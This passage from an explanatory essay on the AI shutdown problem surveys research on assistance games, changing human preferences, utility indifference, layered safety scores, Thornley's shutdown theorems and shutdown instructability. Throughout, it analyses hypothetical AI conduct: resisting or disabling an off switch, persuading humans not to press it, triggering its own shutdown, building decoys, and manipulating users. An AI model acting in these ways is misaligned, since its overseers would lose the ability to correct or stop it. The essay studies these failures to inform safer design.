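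One of their simulations resembles a human losing patience with an AI. An agent tries to reach a corner of a grid, and each barrier it meets raises its chance of giving up and going back by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. The researchers measured errors in the value of the policies each method recovered. For giving up, PRISM had an average error of 5.6, compared with 6.1 for a method with constant switching rates and 6.7 for a comparable method with a single fixed reward. For the agent's main goal, however, the fixed-reward method did slightly better than PRISM, with an error of 2.1 compared with 2.4. (The paper's text credits PRISM with the lowest error on both, but its results table contradicts this.) Allowing for change helped with the new goal but probably weakened the evidence about the old one by splitting the data between them.

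If people switch off an AI after a series of irritations, a model with a constant change rate would miss the build-up. PRISM could detect it, but it needs the complete record before it starts, and an AI whose button is pressed has to decide at once. Sheng and colleagues tried a live version, which fitted about as well but gave goals that were harder to interpret. They also found that adding more goals kept improving the fit, even though on recordings of robot arms a fifth goal only captured brief adjustments of the gripper. We therefore can't tell from a good fit how many times a person has really changed their mind.

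Behavior can also change while utility stays the same, because people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose the person improves with experience, so that the average amount they lose by choosing badly shrinks toward zero. The researchers prove that an observer can then learn to pick good actions by copying the person's latest choice. But no method can always recover how much better one action is than another.

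An AI in this position could learn that the human prefers it off without learning the harm ratio, which it needs to judge how much doubt should make it stop. It can learn more from a human whose choices settle into the noisily rational pattern with a known amount of noise. Such a human errs less often when more is at stake, so the AI can infer the stakes from how often the human errs.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

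An AI doesn't have to reconstruct every change to act well. Researchers who study decisions in changing environments often measure regret, which is how much worse a learner does than some benchmark. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) compare a learner with somebody who knows in advance the loss from each action in every round. They let the losses change in any pattern, but limit the total change over all rounds to a variation budget, V.

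If V grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, no learner can make its average regret per round vanish. If V grows more slowly, some learners can. In one standard case, the learner gets a noisy reading after each round of which direction would have lowered the cost. The lowest achievable regret is then about √T when nothing changes and V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) when something does. Leaving out constant factors, a million rounds give:

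| Total change allowed | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

We can see where these exponents come from by considering a learner that starts from scratch every Δ rounds. It loses about √Δ each time it relearns, or T/√Δ in total. It may also lose up to about V × Δ because its knowledge goes out of date between restarts. The two losses are equal when Δ = (T/V)^(2/3), which makes each one V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the learner should restart every 10,000 rounds if the budget is 1, and every 100 if it is 1,000.

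To choose Δ, the designer needs to know only the total amount of change, not its timing or pattern. This partly answers the commenter's worry, since a single number is much less to know than a full account of how people change. But if the rate of change is constant, as in the worked example, the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner then has some loss per round that further experience can't remove, though it may be small if change is rare.

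Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a less demanding standard for their assistance games, the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. The human's strategy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's assigns a response to each human action. The assistance regret is

α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward the two actually earned),

where α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, in the main results.

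In the proposed solution, the human's algorithm uses past preferences to find a good pair of strategies, plays the human's half and revises the pair only occasionally. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, and each learner can adapt when the human's revisions change its best response. Together, the two algorithms limit the regret over T rounds to about T^(3/4). If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the human can use a series of actions to tell the assistant its new strategy, and the regret falls to about √T, which is close to the lowest possible. Over a million rounds, these bounds are about 32,000 and 1,000 units of reward, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of available actions.

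Their proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than the 63% uses games with many possible signals. A human with k signals can prompt at most k different responses, so the assistant has to find the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences. Computer scientists already knew that even a good approximate answer to this problem is hard to find. This difficulty matters little for a shutdown button, because with two signals and two responses the assistant has only four strategies: always continue, always stop, obey, or do the opposite of what the human signals. A computer can easily compare all four.

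A more serious limitation for answering the 2016 comment is that the assistant sees its reward after every round. If it ignored a justified button press, it would immediately learn how much harm it had done. Besbes and colleagues also give their learner direct feedback on its losses. The AI in the off-switch game instead has to infer the harm from what the human does. These bounds therefore show that an assistant can cope with changing preferences when it can measure its own success, but an overseer may be unable to count on that condition.

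The bounds also require that the human's preferences not depend on earlier rounds. To see why, suppose there are three possible preferences, two signals, and a reward for each round in which the assistant correctly identifies the preference. Some fixed pair of strategies would succeed in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But while the two players are learning, there is always some preference that the assistant would identify at most half the time. If the human has whichever preference that is in each round, the players fall behind the fixed pair by at least one-sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long they play. Real people's preferences do respond to what an assistant does, though people don't choose them to defeat it.

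### Which version of the person counts

Carroll and colleagues, who described Bob and the conspiracy theories, call their model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made one step at a time, consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and one reward function. The dynamic version has several reward functions, and the AI's actions can affect which one the person has. Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

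One proven result concerns an AI that judges each round by the person's preferences in that round. It covers a simple case with two reward functions, where the reward function can switch from the first to the second but not back. If the AI can get more reward per round on average after the switch than it could before, then over a long enough period it will cause the switch, however much reward it loses at first.

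In the worked example, the AI's gain from persuasion is limited because the human can change back, and might have come around anyway, so the AI's influence on the human's attitude fades a little each round. If the AI changes a human's attitude from opposing continuation to favoring it, the AI gains about G/(2h) in total compared with waiting, where h is the rate at which the human changes. The gain is about 50G at a change rate of 1% and about 500G at 0.1%. When people change slowly, the AI can learn more about them, but it also gains more from persuading them.

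Designers could remove this incentive by judging the AI differently. The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The last column shows how each applies to a human who used to favor continuing and now presses the button.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the AI would do about the press |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Stop, or persuade them if that is cheap enough |
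| Final reward | The person's at the end | Try harder to persuade, because objections that don't last count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Continue |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Stop if they would have changed anyway, but perhaps continue if its own conduct changed their mind |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that the AI doesn't affect how they develop | Stop, if the condition allowed it to run at all |
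| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later steps | Stop, unless persuasion pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Whichever ones the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those the person might come to have, each of which must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction | Never have started |

Natural shifts reward is appealing because it lets people develop without rewarding the AI for pushing them to change. But people often press a shutdown button because of something the AI has done. Alice wouldn't have turned against an assistant that had never sent out her data, so her objection might not count under this objective.

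Carroll and colleagues illustrate a further problem with initial reward using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his initial preferences. It has changed what he wants even though it had nothing to gain from the change itself.

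Making the AI shortsighted doesn't reliably help either. An AI that looks only a step or two ahead can't plan a long campaign of persuasion, and it doesn't count the rewards that would come later. But a recommender system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which people click on now but which makes them trust the system less later. A system that looked further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, but it would also have a reason to persuade people slowly.

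Although all eight objectives have serious flaws, Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. This is more reassuring for an assistant that gives advice than for a shutdown button. A friend who gets it wrong can usually be told so the next day, but an AI that has stopped responding to its button may not be correctable.

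An AI may also influence people without planning to. Tomašev and colleagues assume that an assistant pulls its user's values toward its own estimate of them with strength α, while the user tries to adapt to changing circumstances. Their update rules imply that if circumstances change steadily and everybody around the user has the same values, the user falls 1 + α/λ times as far behind as they would without the assistant, where λ is how quickly the assistant updates. With α = 0.1, this factor is 1.2 for an assistant that updates quickly (λ = 0.5) and 11 for one that updates slowly (λ = 0.01).

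Users in the model keep relying on such an assistant because their trust depends on how well it matches them, not on whether either of them has kept up with changes in the world. Such a user might be slow to press a shutdown button, and an AI that treats inaction as evidence would interpret the delay as approval.

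## Making shutdown independent of what the AI has learned

In the designs described so far, the AI decides how to respond to the shutdown button by estimating what the human wants. Treating the human's utility as changing over time keeps that estimate from becoming too firm, but only if the designer picks a suitable rate of change. Many researchers would rather have the AI stop when told, whatever it has come to believe. Carey's small, separately checked shutdown module is one version of this idea. Other versions change the AI's goal. Like Carey's module, they work only if the AI never finds a reason to get around them, however confident it becomes that continuing is good.

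A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explained why CIRL falls short of this. People can correct a CIRL agent's beliefs about its objective, but not the way it forms those beliefs. If the assistant thinks Alice wants the expensive hotel, she can correct it by declining. But if its designers wrongly told it that she always reads the fine print, it will interpret her complaint about that using the same faulty model of her. The commenter wanted people to be able to correct the agent at every such level, but thought that researchers probably lack the mathematical tools to define this.

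### The five requirements and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues state their requirements for a shutdown button as conditions on the utility function that the agent maximizes:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
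4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent pursues its normal goal.

One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down. As in Carey's games, the reward has to match what the agent would expect to get by staying on. If it is too large, the agent may do something alarming to get people to press the button. The right amount also changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it has more to lose from being off, so the reward has to increase.

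Utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, recalculates the payment automatically. Let U_N score the normal goal and U_S score how well the agent shuts down. If the agent's first action is a, its utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same total utility whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any U_N just to change the chance of a press. Once the button is pressed, f(a) is fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down.

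As the AI in the worked example becomes surer that continuing is good, the compensation for shutting down rises to match, so it would stop at the first press even after a million rounds without one.

However, the technique fails the fourth requirement, because until someone presses the button, the agent plans as if nobody ever will. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the control software for heavy machines on a building site. The agent wouldn't accept any inconvenience to make them stop when someone presses the button, however much harm the machines would do by carrying on.

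It also fails the third. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average without a press is 10, and the agent receives the same 10 in compensation after tails. It builds the arm because it then gets 10 either way, instead of an average of 5. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

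In the worked example, this quirk protects the switch at first. At a harm ratio of 100 and after two quiet rounds, another round without a press is worth about 0.99G if the human was free to press, because their silence is favourable evidence. If the AI has disabled the switch, the silence is no evidence at all, and the round is worth only 0.72G. So the AI leaves the switch alone. After ten quiet rounds, the difference is less than a billionth of G, and the AI would make no noticeable effort to repair a broken switch. It still responds to a press as it did before, but its confidence has removed its reason to make sure that a press gets through.

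Carey and Everitt describe a later version, causal indifference, that handles the building site better. The agent prepares both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, and ignores its own influence over which happens, so it has a reason to build machines that stop. But it still has no reason to keep the human properly informed, so the human may never learn that they should press the button.

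### Deference with a higher priority than the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate scores and adds them with very unequal weights. The weights below are illustrative.

| Score | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the human's decision, instead of acting or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | 7 |
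| Switch access | Not changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | Telling the human only true things | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| Caution | Not closing off other future options | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| Task | Doing the job well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

If the AI waits for the human, its total is at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it does as badly as possible on everything else. If it bypasses the human, its total is at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, even if everything else goes perfectly. So the AI waits, whatever it believes about the task.

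This works because the task score has a ceiling. Even an AI that is certain the human wants it to continue can add only 1 to its total by continuing, and no evidence about the human's wishes changes the 14 points it would lose by not waiting. In CIRL, by contrast, the benefits of deferring and acting are both measured in the same utility, so enough confidence can lead the AI to act instead of deferring.

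Nayebi proves this for a single round of a game like the partially observable off-switch game. The result holds whatever each player knows and however often the human makes mistakes, so it avoids the odd cases in which giving the human more information makes the AI consult them less. In this game, however, shutdown happens automatically once the AI has waited and the human has said no. The theorem therefore shows that the AI leaves the decision to the human, but not that it would obey a message it was free to ignore.

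The AI's confidence in its plan can still affect what it tells the human. If several true and harmless messages are available, the AI picks the one that leads to the best task score. An AI that is sure its plan is good will pick the message most likely to win approval.

Deference also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The AI defers perfectly, and the human loses 2 instead of 1. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human rejects any action they believe is worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average.

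In practice, the AI would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi proves that if the errors in the scores and in the AI's planning are small, the chance of failure in a single round is also small. The abstract describes the score errors as averages, but the theorem requires them to be small in every possible situation. This is much harder to achieve than a small average error, especially in the unusual situations where people most need the button.

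The guarantee for many rounds is weaker. It applies to an AI that discounts the future, counting a reward in the next round only γ times as much as the same reward now. Each safety margin has to exceed anything the AI could gain in later rounds. The conditions can hold together only if γ is below 1/11, because the weights must be in descending order and raising any of them also increases what the AI could gain later. Nayebi gives a higher limit, one third at best. For more patient AIs, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping the task score wouldn't help because the safety scores alone produce the 1/11 limit.

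A patient AI would be a problem for the design as well as the proof. The AI earns 7 points for each round in which it defers and none after it shuts down, so it has a reason to stay on. It might disable the switch once, losing about 20 points, and then wait for the human's decision in every later round even though it could no longer be shut down. Three or four rounds would make up for the loss.

Even for an impatient AI, the bound on the chance of failure grows at least elevenfold with each extra round, so the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful unless the scores and the planning are perfect. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds requires the worst round to be worth at least as much as the best possible one, which is true of hardly any real task.

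Nayebi lists several further limits. Existing measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but not yet for agents that use tools for hours. Robots and programming agents have so many possible actions that the caution score is hard to define. If an attacker rewrites the AI, no general procedure can determine whether the new version will ever misbehave, but checking it over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

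### Why useful agents care about the button

Patience also causes problems for designs other than Nayebi's. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

Thornley proves that an agent will try to prevent a press of its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The proof assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and doesn't mind interfering as such. It also assumes that interfering changes only the chance of a press.

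At first, the AI in the worked example doesn't fit these assumptions. Disabling the switch changes more than the chance of a press, because the human can then no longer stop the AI when continuing would be bad. As the AI grows more confident, this protection seems worth less to it, and it becomes more like the agents in the theorem.

An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or considers them exactly equal. Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build such an agent without a preference about its shutdown button. Suppose the agent can discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it considers three facts in a short run exactly as good as two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with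 a long run, it can be indifferent about at most six. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to care when it is shut down.

According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. A useful agent should be patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If it cares only about the number of facts it discovers, it will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering 101 tomorrow.

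Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, or talk people out of pressing the real one. Soares and colleagues similarly object that penalizing manipulation gives the agent a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, responds to the first theorem with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers under a condition, such as having received a request. This is a fair description of obedience, but a designer still needs a way to preserve the second kind of preference in an agent that can predict the request and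 might act before it comes.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley suggests looking for agents with incomplete preferences, which are common in people. Someone may be unable to choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and still be unable to choose after the seaside hotel takes ten dollars off. If they had valued the two equally, the discount would have led them to choose the sea.

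The proposal is to train an agent to have preferences between two possible runs, or trajectories, only if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both. If the lengths differ, it has no preference, however good or bad either run is. The agent must also be sensible enough not to give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them.

Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. Resisting uses resources that would have made one paperclip.

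| | Paperclips if shutdown comes after one step | Paperclips if it comes after two steps | Chance of a second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent with preferences only between runs of equal length compares the two options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length, so it allows shutdown. It ignores the chance of a second step, as if its actions could not affect when shutdown comes.

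This agent's reason not to resist shutdown doesn't depend on whether it wants what people want or how sure it is of their wishes. Even if it became certain that the human loved paperclips, resisting would still waste a paperclip, whether the agent ran for a short time or a long one.

An exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist would be good news for the agent, for example by showing that it was more powerful than it had thought and could make ten paperclips in the second step. Resisting would then be better for the longer run and worse for the shorter one, and the agent might do it. But an agent that already knows its own abilities learns little from surviving, and resisting still uses up resources. This design should therefore become more reliable as the agent learns, which is the opposite of what happens in CIRL.

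The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary its choice. This has worked in simple agents, but that doesn't establish whether it works in much more capable ones. The theory also assumes that pressing the shutdown button actually switches the agent off.

An agent that doesn't care when it shuts down can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn its owner $1 legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it is still running afterwards, it makes another $100 either way. The agent steals because that brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down early, even though stealing averages only $3 and honest work averages $100. The owner can at least shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem generally carry a high "safety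 tax", meaning that they make AI systems perform worse, and this example shows how large the loss can be.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the other end, by defining what a controllable AI would have to do. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the AI shuts down whenever the human asks.
- Vigilance: the AI makes sure that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse on average than shutting down.
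- Caution: shutting down never leaves the human worse off on average than a neutral baseline, so the AI can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Such an AI provably benefits the human, or at least does no harm on average. Whenever shutting down would be better as far as the human can tell, the human asks for it and the AI obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as it would be if the AI always shut down, and because the AI is cautious, that average is no worse than the baseline.

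They also prove that obedience and vigilance keep the human in control after a change of mind. If the human's values and behavior changed, the AI would still serve the human at least as well as shutting down would, provided the human didn't become less vigilant. Obedience and vigilance are also the only way to guarantee this.

An AI that has only learned what the human wants meets a weaker standard, shutdown alignment, which requires it to shut down when it should, but not necessarily because someone asked. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user wants, and then does the opposite of what the user tells it. The user still gets the right outcome, but if they came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would always fail them. A CIRL agent that has become certain of the human's values can be in the same position, since it no longer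 needs the human's instruction to decide what to do.

A shutdown instructable AI obeys the shutdown button however confident it becomes about human values, because obedience is part of the definition. Building such an AI is difficult. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that picks the most useful policy among those that meet all three conditions. But the algorithm needs the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution exactly, and a designer who had that function would have much less need for a button. Carey and Everitt hope that approximations will be enough, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools that detect lying, and penalties for side effects that are hard to reverse.

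Vigilance is also hard for people. The human in the worked example fails to press the button in 5% of the rounds in which they should. At even odds and a harm ratio of 100, an AI that obeyed every press and otherwise continued would lose about 2G per round on average. The CIRL agent does better in the first round because it stays off even when the human permits it to continue.

An AI could stop whenever the human presses the button, and use what it has learned only to decide whether to continue or stop when the human doesn't press it. In the worked example, this AI would be as cautious as the CIRL agent in the first round and would still respond to the button in the thousandth.

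### Mistaken and malicious presses

Defenders of utility uncertainty reply that an AI with a fixed shutdown rule also obeys presses it should ignore. For example, the toddler in the self-driving car could stop it on the highway. Such an AI also loses value whenever the human makes a mistake, as the worked example and the simulations by Milli and colleagues showed, and it loses far more if the first press is final.

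An adviser on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* doubted in a comment that strict corrigibility is either attainable or desirable. The adviser would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is really uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated, which the critics doubt. The adviser also acknowledged the danger of a wrong model, and concluded that designers need some of both approaches but lack a good theory for combining them.

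Some advocates of human control also accept that obedience should have limits. Carey and Everitt write that designers will sometimes have to restrict users' control, because users may make unreasonable or harmful requests. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because an AI that should stop in one situation may need to keep going in another. For example, an AI that runs an electricity network can't safely switch off immediately.

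Designers can deal with many malicious presses without making the AI guess what the human wants. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents stop when told, the agent can check a digital signature to verify that a shutdown request comes from an authorized operator. This check won't catch an operator's mistake, and someone might steal the key. But whether a signature is valid doesn't depend on how many quiet rounds the AI has seen.

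A designer may still prefer a button that works no matter who or what presses it. If a falling rock hits the button, the AI stops for no good reason and someone has to restart it. But if the AI tries to distinguish people from rocks, it may get this wrong in an emergency.

The worked example gives a rough idea of when a fixed rule is worth what it gives up. Suppose the AI has become certain that continuing is good, and the designer has to decide whether it should obey a press anyway. If the AI is right, obeying loses G in the 5% of rounds when the human slips. If it is wrong, obeying saves 100G in the 95% of rounds when the human presses correctly. Obedience is the better rule if the odds that the AI is wrong are above

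0.05 / (0.95 × 100) = 1/1,900.

This is the same threshold of 1,900 as in the original example, but the odds are now the designer's rather than the AI's. They include the possibility that the AI's model of the human is wrong, which the AI may never consider. If pranksters doubled the rate of unwanted presses, the break-even odds would rise only to about 1 in 950, and few designers could be that sure of a new system. With a harm ratio of 1, however, the break-even odds are 1 to 19, and a designer who has thoroughly tested a hotel-booking assistant might reasonably let it use its own judgment.
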